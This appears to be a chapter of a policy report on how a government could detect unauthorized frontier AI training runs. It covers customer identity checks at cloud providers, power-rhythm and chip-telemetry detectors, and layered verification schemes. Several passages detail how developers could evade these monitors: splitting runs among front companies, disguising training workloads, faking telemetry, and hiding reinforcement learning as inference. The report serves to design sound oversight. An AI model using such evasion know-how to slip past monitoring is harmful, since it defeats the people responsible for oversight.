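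### A run divided among several providers

Customer evasion also increased when bank reports jumped. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly divide the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers. Each would then bill it for about 17 million H100-hours, well below the first warning level.

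Adding up the bills would expose the run if the developer used its own name each time. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, though US antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. They note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have found it acceptable to share information about cybersecurity threats, and they propose official guidance or statutory protection. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would be simpler for a government to collect the totals itself. Neither approach would connect four customers with different names and no visible link between them.

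A lower threshold would force the developer to use more names but would also give investigators more innocent customers to check. The table shows this trade-off, again assuming that 5 million H100-equivalents are for rent.

| Trigger per customer | Customers needed to stay below it, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Same, 10^27 FLOP | Most customers that could reach the trigger at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 H100s | 5 | 41 | about 630 |
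| 5,000 H100s | 7 | 65 | 1,000 |
| 760 H100s | 43 | 424 | about 6,600 |

Under the trigger in the November 2026 rule, a developer would need 43 customers that looked genuine for the 10^26 FLOP run and more than 400 for the 10^27 FLOP run. Each would need money, paperwork and people willing to sign for it, and any of those people could talk. The developer would also have to make chips in different buildings work together. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer one large cluster with fast links, although training across distant sites is becoming more practical. It seems very difficult to divide a run of 10^27 FLOP this way, but not to divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among five to seven customers.

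In 2025, Fist and Emmanouil Seferis argued that the government could detect divided training runs if each provider classified its customers' workloads. Investigators could then exclude inference and add up only the training, which would leave far fewer customers to compare. The argument depends on how well providers can recognize training without seeing the code.

No government has tried know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI training, so no one has measured a detection rate for any of these cases. Banking is only a loose comparison, because a money launderer can choose among thousands of banks and move small sums, whereas few companies can supply thousands of linked H100s.

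### Why the industry objected

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to withdraw the 2024 rule. Its most relevant objection was that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers, so they cannot know when someone is training a model or whether that model is dangerous. It wanted providers to be able to rely on the customer's own certification instead. That may be reasonable for lawful customers, but a company breaking a training ban would sign a false certification.

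Egan and Heim answer that providers can notice a large customer without seeing inside its work, because the bill already lists the type and number of chips. Both sides seem to be right. Providers can use billing records to identify the few customers capable of a frontier training run, but the coalition's objection still applies to finding out whether any of them is doing one.

The coalition also objected that providers would have to verify the identity of their American customers to be sure that they were not foreign. This was a serious complaint about a rule meant for foreigners, but under a domestic monopoly, checking Americans would be the purpose of the law.

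The coalition was also concerned about cost. Commerce had estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of banks in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. It also thought the rule would affect far more companies than the 25 providers in Commerce's low estimate, because the definition of a cloud service was so broad that it might include blog platforms and photo storage. The closest census category has more than 17,000 companies.

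These figures are a good argument against checking every web-hosting customer but a weak one against a scheme limited to large clusters. Even at $4,500 each, reviewing the 6,600 customers in the bottom row of the table would cost about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the price of one 10^26 FLOP run. If reviews were triggered at 7,900 chips, they would cost under $3 million. The time is more worrying, since a 210-day review would end long after a 90-day run, unless the customer had to wait for the result before getting any chips.

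Critics also doubted that KYC would work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers, and the coalition quoted its findings at length. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described KYC as costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse. But that evidence is about hackers, who can use cheap servers briefly and quickly replace any they lose. A developer in the middle of a frontier run can't easily find another 32,000 linked chips, so losing its account would hurt it much more.

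The 2024 rule called for reports on a customer's training practices, but Fist noted that the cloud company collecting that information is often the customer's direct competitor. Google, for example, rents out chips and also builds frontier models. A higher threshold would not solve this problem. Fist suggested hardware that could verify facts about a workload without revealing the code or data. He was writing about foreign developers, but without something like it, American developers would have the same reason to worry about sharing information with a competitor.

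### Companies that are their own providers

KYC applies to case C, where a developer rents its chips. It would not reveal a secret new site or a training run inside a data center that the developer owns. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI together had just over half of the capacity that Epoch AI attributed to the five best-equipped developers in December 2025. None of them has to pass a provider's identity check to use its own chips.

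A KYC law would be most awkward to apply to cloud companies that build their own models. Google, for example, would have to verify outside customers who rented large clusters, but its own researchers could use a larger one without any outside company knowing. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of extending their scheme to in-house computing. Large technology companies would then monitor their own use and keep records, though Commerce would probably need new authority to require this. The records would help an auditor, but a company under suspicion could falsify them.

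The share of computing covered by know-your-customer (KYC) checks could also shrink if Anthropic, now one of the largest renters, moves work into the data centers it plans to build. Anthropic's identity is already known at the sites it rents, but to enforce a monopoly on training, the government would also have to know what the company's 800,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle were computing.

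## Can power and hardware readings show that a data center is training a model?

At a known site, inspectors could try to infer what the chips are computing from the electricity they draw, because training and inference use power in different patterns. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection, but researchers have since measured several.

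### The rhythm of training

A large training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange results over the network and draw less power until the next step begins. Because they do this in unison, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses typical figures from earlier research, with the computing phase filling 55% to 80% of each step and power draw falling by about 30% during the exchange.

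Power draw can swing widely during training. Scher and Thiergart point out that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the data center's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the power draw of just 16 servers training an image-generation model swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts.

Inference also makes a chip's power use rise and fall. The chip first reads the prompt, which takes heavy calculation, then writes the answer one word fragment at a time, which depends more on memory and draws less power. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds and removes them at every step, so different chips' swings rarely line up. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of measured power readings, chips serving a model show repeated swings but not the deep, regular drops that occur during fine-tuning (further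 training of a finished model) whenever the chips pause to save a copy. Swings alone are therefore weak evidence of training, and an inspector has to look for a regular rhythm.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and a detector that looks for one fixed frequency can then lose the signal. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, 59% when it wandered by 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

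Their own detector follows the rhythm as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how far the swing at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the typical level in that frame.
3. It searches for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that stands out most. The path loses points whenever it moves to a different frequency.
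4. It raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

score = (sum of contrasts along the best path − penalty × frequency steps moved) / number of frames.

Viterbi tracking, which engineers use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves, looks for a slowly bending path that follows a signal from frame to frame. A training run scores highly because one such path follows its signal in nearly every frame, while the noise from inference contains no such path.

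### What a meter on the power supply could detect

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on a simulated data center in which one large training run took 90% of the AI power and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison version, inference replaced the large run and the small jobs stayed. They set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows in the comparison version caused a false alarm. When the developer did not try to hide the large run, the tracker detected every run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs at the most extreme drift.

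The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Monthly or even hourly utility records would therefore be useless for this purpose, so the government would have to install its own meters.

The simulated developers who tried to hide training knew the detector and its threshold. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The most effective concealment they found hid 73% of windows. Because a frontier run lasts for weeks, they also combined the evidence from all the windows in a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This test flagged 44% of the concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

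Watching for longer with the same test might not catch the other 13%, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time. The 87% detection rate is also an average over runs with varied characteristics, and a developer who knew the detector well might evade it more often than average.

Hiding training took much more computation, at least on a small scale. With the most effective concealment, a language model of 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after careful tuning. A second type of concealment needed 267% more and was less effective, since the day-long test detected every such run within six hours.

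If the 93% figure held for frontier models, a 90-day run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would need about 62,000 H100s instead of 32,000, and would cost around $270 million instead of $140 million. The increase might not deter a company prepared to break the law for a frontier model. At Colossus 2, the run would use about 6% of the site's capacity instead of 3%. A run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP would use 56% instead of 29%, which would be much harder to explain to anyone who audited the chips' time. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment, and the overhead of hiding their training could be different.

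The study's biggest weakness is that all its power data are synthetic. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real readings. They plan to repeat the work with a meter on a real group of chips. Until someone does, the 96% and 87% figures are untested predictions about data centers.

Training runs that use a small share of a data center may also be harder to detect. The tracker missed nothing in the simulations even when the large run took only a fifth of the AI power, but a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3% of Colossus 2. Separate meters for each hall or row of servers would make such a run stand out more. Inspectors may need to meter closer to the chips anyway, because data centers have a lawful reason to install equipment that smooths their power draw to help the grid,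 and a meter on the grid side of that equipment could miss the rhythm of training.

The tracker also can't distinguish training from other work with the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested three detectors more elaborate than the tracker on five simulated loads that were not training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and an oscillating power controller. Each detector flagged each load at least 97% of the time. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-management system produced its own rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz. Companies that process large batches of requests offline might set off alarms without training anything.

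### Reading the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already provide readings of their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, collected once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, and the data traffic in and out. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development and so has an interest in showing that such a halt could be monitored.

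Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier made up of 400 decision trees, which vote on each 30-second window, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked almost perfectly on chip models it had not seen before. Training stands out partly because it takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, since calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as much as running the model forward.

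The accuracy figure is less useful to an inspector than it sounds, because about 62% of the runs in the dataset were training. The classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If only one window in a hundred were training, about three out of four flags would be wrong. A chip doing only lawful inference produces 2,880 windows a day, so at the 3.06% rate it could cause about 88 false flags daily. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in unusual workloads.

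Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to fool the classifier and retraining it to resist them. It caught every disguised run of a type it had been trained on. The hardest disguises were made by designers who could study the previous version of the classifier, and it caught 43% to 87% of these when it had not been trained on their type. Disguised runs on several chips were easier to catch than those on one, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them. That is encouraging, since frontier runs use many chips, but the largest machine in the study had eight. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 4,000 such machines.

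An inspector could instead use an external probe to measure the current going into a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only these recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's parameters.

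The four types of concealment tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them, but detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. A separate rule that checked for the dip raised detection of the fourth type to at least 98%.

However, their inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two versions of their classifier on new recordings from an H200. The version trained to resist concealment flagged all the lawful prompt-reading as training. The original flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed the hidden training run that most resembled inference. These results show that a classifier can fail on somebody else's dataset even if it does well on its own.

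Kimpson proposes checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Inspectors first record the chip's current during each permitted type of work, and a monitor then raises an alarm when the current stops matching those recordings, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. In tests on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

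That false-alarm rate would still be far too high for whole data centers. One alarm in 8.8 hours is 2.7 a day, so 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 a day. The chip was also idle for most of the test and generated answers for less than half an hour, which is too short to establish a false-alarm rate for a busy data center.

The monitor also needs complete and current recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left one permitted type of work out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all work of that type. With a short recording from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same lawful work on other days. A company that serves many models would need a large, frequently updated set of recordings. If the company corrupted them, the monitor could miss all the hidden training without raising any alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly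 run known training to check that the monitor still detected it.

| Study | What it measured | Tested on | Main result | Hardest concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole site | Simulated data centers | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms, in five minutes | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from inside each chip | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% caught |
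| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current compared with declared work | One H200 | All 188 hidden bouts caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows caught, but without the type that did best in the two studies above |

All the real measurements come from Nvidia chips. The studies didn't test Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so inspectors would have to start again with new recordings for those chips.

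### Who controls the readings?

A chip's own readings pass through software that the data center's operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Improving the classifier would not help, because it would still be analyzing false data.

Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the hardware prevents tampering, and they list three safeguards. The monitor must read the values from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign its reports with a secret key and mark each one as fresh, so that nobody can substitute or replay them. The monitoring program must prove when it starts that nobody has replaced it with a version that labels everything as inference.

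Such protected readings and monitoring software did not yet exist in October 2026, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a related device, a meter inside the chip that counts its operations, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one. A government that wanted to start sooner would have to rely on meters outside the chip.

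The need for protection depends on who is trying to cheat. In case C, where a developer rents chips, the compute provider runs the machines, and the customer normally can't alter the hardware or the software that collects the readings. An honest provider could therefore start using a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's without new chips. This would provide the workload classification that Fist and Seferis's plan for catching divided runs depends on. In case B, the company under suspicion controls everything in the building, so the government would need its own meters there and probably on-site staff to look after them.

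Outside meters also need protection from tampering. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspectors own the meter and that it would show signs of any tampering. Ansari argues that such equipment in general need only reveal tampering, not make it impossible, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This standard seems especially suitable inside the United States, where the government could send inspectors to a site with a broken seal the same day and prosecute whoever broke it. A few meters on the main power lines of each hall would be much easier to seal and check than a probe on each of several hundred thousand chips.

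### Hundreds of false alarms a year

The Energy Information Administration's planned survey would cover about 1,400 data centers. Suppose that the government put a meter at each one and restarted the day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues every morning. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would produce

1,400 × 0.001 = 1.4 false alarms a day, or about 500 a year.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a daily rate between 0.05% and 0.44%. Across 1,400 sites, that would mean about 260 to 2,250 false alarms a year. Acting on every suspicious five-minute window would produce far more. With 288 windows a day at each site, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day.

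If one of the 1,400 sites were hiding a 90-day training run, the day-long test would probably flag it on the first day. Over the full 90 days, the test would also produce about 126 false alarms at other sites. Requiring a second alarm at the same site the next day would remove most of these, and would usually still catch the hidden run. Chance alone would produce two such alarms in a row only about once every two years nationwide.

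Repetition wouldn't help with a site whose lawful work has a training-like rhythm, because the site could set off the alarm every day. It also wouldn't help with lawful training, which the 500 false alarms don't include. The simulated data centers had some small training jobs in the background, and the threshold allowed for them. But under a monopoly, a company might use a whole site for permitted training for a few days, and the tracker would correctly detect it. If one site in ten were doing this, there would be 140 such alarms a day.

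### What follows an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections. An anomaly starts an inquiry but does not establish that anyone has broken the rules. For a domestic monopoly, the inquiry might go as follows.

1. **Equipment.** Inspectors check the meter and compare the rhythm with a list of those that the site's own machinery is known to produce.
2. **Explanation.** The operator names the jobs that were running at the time, and the government compares them with its permits.
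3. **Location.** If the explanation is doubtful, inspectors take readings from individual halls or racks to find the chips responsible.
4. **Size.** They estimate how much computation the job has used so far.
5. **Inspection.** They visit the site, examine the job's records and perhaps run part of the declared work again to see whether it uses the same amount of power.

Most alarms would probably end at the second step if the government had a good list of permitted jobs. If the average inquiry took two inspectors one week, 500 inquiries a year would keep about 20 people busy, which is affordable. The government could not afford to handle the 140 alarms a day from lawful training unless companies announced their permitted runs in advance, so that a computer could match most alarms to those runs automatically.

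Estimating the size of a run is difficult because the rhythm gives almost no indication of it. A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP and a forbidden one of 10^26 FLOP could both have a rhythm that repeats once a second. Total electricity use doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because the energy per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

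In their paper on total energy, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power meter would fail to rule out even if inspectors knew what the declared work was and which number format it used. They expressed the answer as a share of the chip's peak capacity:

hidden share = largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the reading / peak capacity for declared work.

Measurements on A100 chips put the upper limit on hidden computation at 1.16 as a share of the chip's capacity. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In an actual test, researchers hid computation worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without increasing its total energy use beyond what honest work could explain. With further checks and assumptions, the limit fell to 0.059. One of those checks requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed,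 and no method of verifying it is ready for use.

Even in that best case, a large training run could go undetected at Colossus 2. The site's peak capacity over 90 days is about 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, based on the H100's 16-bit speed. If the results for single chips applied to the whole site, a hidden share of 0.059 would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^26. A hidden share of 0.41 would be 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so they could rule out neither. Total energy is therefore a weak check on the size of a run, and inspectors would depend more on the site's records of what each chip did.

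### Would reinforcement learning look like inference?

The rhythm comes from training in which all the chips repeat the same short step together. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it takes most of the time. In the real workloads described in *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

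The best evidence on power use comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published detailed energy figures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that writing answers took 87% of the energy in the final training stages of the largest reasoning model. The chips writing answers drew about 600 watts each, and the paper calls this work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips doing the actual training drew only 130 to 220 watts on average, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for answers.

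How much of the pattern remains depends on how the chips are arranged. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three common arrangements. In the first, the same chips alternate between writing answers and training. In the second, separate groups of chips do the two jobs and wait for each other after every round. Both should make power alternate slowly. In the third, the two groups work at the same time without waiting for each round to finish, so most of the alternation disappears. Olmo 3's developers used the third arrangement to save time, not to hide anything.

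Even where the alternation remains, the tracker would probably miss it. The tracker looks for cycles of roughly one second, but Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 word fragments, which usually take a model minutes to write. The groups of chips that did the training might show the faster rhythm in short bursts, but they used a small part of the energy. Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia also developed software that cut energy use by up to 16.9% by adjusting the chips' clock speeds during reinforcement learning. If such software became common, the power readings of both lawful and unlawful runs would keep changing, and detectors would need frequent retraining.

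None of the detection studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so there is no measured detection rate for it. Much of it would probably look like inference in power readings for the whole site. Network traffic might still reveal it. Answers generated for training stay inside the building, unlike those sent to the public. The chips generating them also have to load a new version of the model after each update, and an inspector could look for the resulting traffic. Nobody has yet published a test of either idea for detecting hidden training.

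For a model built from scratch, this gap is fairly small. Olmo 3's largest model took about 1.12 million chip-hours before its versions split, and most of that was ordinary training, which has a regular rhythm. The later stages of the reasoning version took only about 97,000 more. The proportions may be very different at frontier companies, which publish little about them. The gap is most serious for a company that already has a strong model, trained before the monopoly began. It could improve that model with reinforcement learning alone, in a building where inference is lawful, and most of the electricity would go to work that looks like answering customers.

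## Which training runs would the combined signals catch, and which would they miss?

A power meter might not detect reinforcement learning inside a lawful data center, and it is no use in a building that nobody has found. The table compares the five signals for a secret new site (case A), the developer's own known site (case B) and rented chips (case C).

| Signal | Case A: secret site | Case B: own known site | Case C: rented chips | How soon | Main failure |
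|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with audits | Chips missing from their registered address | Nothing, since the chips are where they should be | Which provider owns the chips | At the sale or the next audit | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Data-center register | That the site is illegal, once someone finds it | Owner and capacity | The tenant, if owners have to name tenants | Quarterly or yearly | False descriptions |
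| Electricity records and satellite images | Construction, a large load, heat | That the site is running | That the site is running | Often a year or more before the run | Small sites, and lookalikes such as bitcoin mines |
| Customer checks | Nothing | Nothing | Who ordered a large cluster | Before the run, if the provider checks at signing | Front companies and divided orders |
| Power and hardware readings | Nothing until someone finds the site | That training is probably under way | The same, with the provider's help | Within about a day | Reinforcement learning, and lawful training that looks the same |

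A site drawing one gigawatt would be very hard to hide. It could hold about 590,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in seven weeks. Its owner would have to buy about 6% of the assumed US stock of 10 million chips, find a gigawatt of power, and build for a year or more in view of satellites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) thinks developers could get around most compute rules by scattering their chips, but still considers a single data center of frontier size impossible to hide. The 55 MW site for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to mistake for something else, so the purchase of 32,000 chips might be the better clue.

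The hardest training run to catch is one that uses diverted capacity inside a lawful site. The chips are at their registered address, the utility expects the load, and no outside provider checks the customer. The government has only the readings from inside the building, which show neither the size of a run nor whether anyone authorized it.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the forbidden run gets smaller, and they think governments could keep known sites under control. But they assume much more access, with inspectors in the building, cameras, meters on the power and network, and reruns of declared jobs. If doubts remain, the government cuts the power, which would stop a forbidden run but also the company's lawful inference. Case B is therefore the hardest case for a government that watches mostly from outside,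 and it becomes manageable only with people and equipment inside.

### How much do several signals add?

Suppose that three signals each catch 70% of unauthorized runs, and that a failure of one makes failures of the others no more likely. All three then miss a run only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so together they catch 97.3%:

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

False alarms add up in the same way. The next table assumes that there are 1,400 innocent sites and that each signal flags 5% of them.

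| The government investigates when | Unauthorized runs caught | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal raises an alarm | 97.3% | 200 |
| At least two do | 78.4% | 10 |
| All three do | 34.3% | Usually none |

The 97.3% figure assumes that the signals are independent. Suppose instead that a company describes its site falsely, and that in 25% of cases the lie defeats all three signals. In the other 75%, each signal works 93% of the time, so each still catches 70% of runs overall. Together they catch just under 75%, and adding more signals with the same weakness could never raise the total above 75%. A whistleblower program that exposed only half of all runs, but worked equally well whatever the company had declared, would raise the total to about 87%.

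The real signals can often fail for the same reason. A data-center register and an operator's answer to a power alarm both depend on the company's honesty. In case C, one front company can put a false name on both the register's tenant list and the provider's identity check. Satellite images and utility records come from different sources, but a bitcoin mine would explain the evidence from both, and both could miss a site of a few megawatts. Chip telemetry and power meters could both miss reinforcement learning.

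Three kinds of evidence seem close to independent: sales records from chip manufacturers and sellers, power and heat that the government measures itself, and testimony from people who worked on the run. Faking a chip's location does not hide a building's heat, and hiding both would not stop an employee from reporting the run. But all three depend on the run's size, because a smaller run needs fewer chips, less power and fewer people.

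A company can also choose where to break the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a rational violator will take the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the government would catch 95% of runs at secret sites, 70% on rented chips and 30% at developers' own sites, its real detection rate would be close to 30%, not the average of 65%. Better satellite images would barely raise that rate, because they mainly help find secret sites.

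### Catching a run before it ends

Construction gives the government a year or more to notice a new site, but a missing permit is weak evidence of a secret run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life cycle, so some owners will start building before their permits arrive even if they plan no secret run.

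Monitors would have much less time to catch a run at a site that already exists. If a power meter triggered an alarm within a day and the inquiry took another week, a 90-day run would be about 9% complete when the inquiry ended, while a quarterly report might not arrive until after the run was over. But Colossus 2, using all its chips, could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under three days, before the inquiry was complete.

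To stop a run that fast, inspectors would have to pause the work before investigating it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists temporary pauses among the costlier possible responses to ambiguous evidence. At $2 per H100-hour, pausing all of Colossus 2 for a day would cost about $53 million in lost computing, so the government could not do it for every alarm.

If the government finds out about an unauthorized training run too late, it can punish the company but not undo the training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive.

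A developer can make a run less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer, but only up to a point. A run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

He estimates that computation per dollar currently grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold. As continuous rates, these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and the limit is one year divided by their sum, or about 4.5 months. With the much slower growth he assumes under a strict treaty, the limit rises to two years.

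A state program that used its monopoly to slow down could make rival runs easier to hide by giving rivals more time to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 21,000 H100s and 36 MW to finish in 4.5 months, but only 3,900 H100s and less than 7 MW to finish in two years. But a longer run also gives people more time to notice it. If the chance of exposure were 5% a month, the government would catch 21% of the 4.5-month runs and 71% of the two-year runs.

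### Layers designed for treaties

Researchers have worked out the most detailed schemes for combining evidence with treaties between rival states in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers:

- security features inside the chips, which log what each chip does;
- devices that copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power draw and similar signals from outside the chip;
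- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence work by national agencies.

Each layer is meant to show, by itself, that declared work is genuine and permitted, that known data centers are doing no other work, and that no hidden clusters exist. Satellite images, inspections to find hidden clusters, and classifiers that distinguish training from inference serve only as supplements, because each covers only part of this or is too easy to circumvent. By that standard, much of what the US government could use soonest is supplementary. The three technical layers still need substantial research, while the three that rely on people could start with little preparation.

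For known sites, Scher and Thiergart rely on compute accounting, which has to explain nearly all of a site's chip-hours. A verifier checks the operator's log by repeating small parts of some jobs on trusted chips and comparing the results. The sample can be small. If false entries hid a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2, which would use 3% of the site's chip time, re-running 99 random entries of equal length would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that operators should commit to their records before anyone picks the sample.

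The logs also have to be precise, which is harder. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job declared as 10^25 FLOP may actually take 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors had to accept a margin that wide across a whole site, a hidden run using 3% of the site's capacity would fall well within it.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the links between groups of chips. Inspectors would check that the chips were wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text inference needs little traffic between groups, but ordinary large-scale training needs a lot. A single group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would not need access to code, and cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the wiring.

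Slow links might also hinder reinforcement learning, since a one-terabyte model update takes more than two hours to load at one gigabit per second. But bandwidth limits could interfere with lawful work on images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make the limits less effective.

Equipment for such schemes may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a proposal for a US–China agreement called Plan A, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center.

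### What becomes easier at home

Treaty schemes need so much unfinished technology because inspectors have to check a rival's computers without learning its secrets. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace this technology. For example, an inspector who can read the code on a cluster doesn't have to infer what it is running from its power draw. They also want a data center that both sides trust for rerunning declared jobs, which would be difficult to build for the US and China. For domestic monitoring, the US government could use its own data center, although companies might reasonably object to handing their code to a government that runs a rival program.

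Scher and Thiergart expect domestic developers to be less capable than states, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers. Rahman rates measures against scattered training separately for states and for everyone else, but these ratings are his judgments, not measured detection rates.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
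| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Of the signals, whistleblowing improves most in a domestic setting, because an employee in California can call a federal agency and stay under the protection of US courts. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 OpenAI contributors. If a forbidden run involved as many people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the government would have a 94% chance of hearing about it. If only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18%, and it would probably be lower still because the company would choose its most loyal people.

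Rewards could make people more likely to report unauthorized training. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Rahman, who wants a similar program for unauthorized training. The size of the reward would depend on the fine, however. At the SEC's rates, an informant would get at most $3,000 under the $10,000 maximum fine in Commerce's 2024 rule, but $14 million to $42 million if the fine equaled the $140 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

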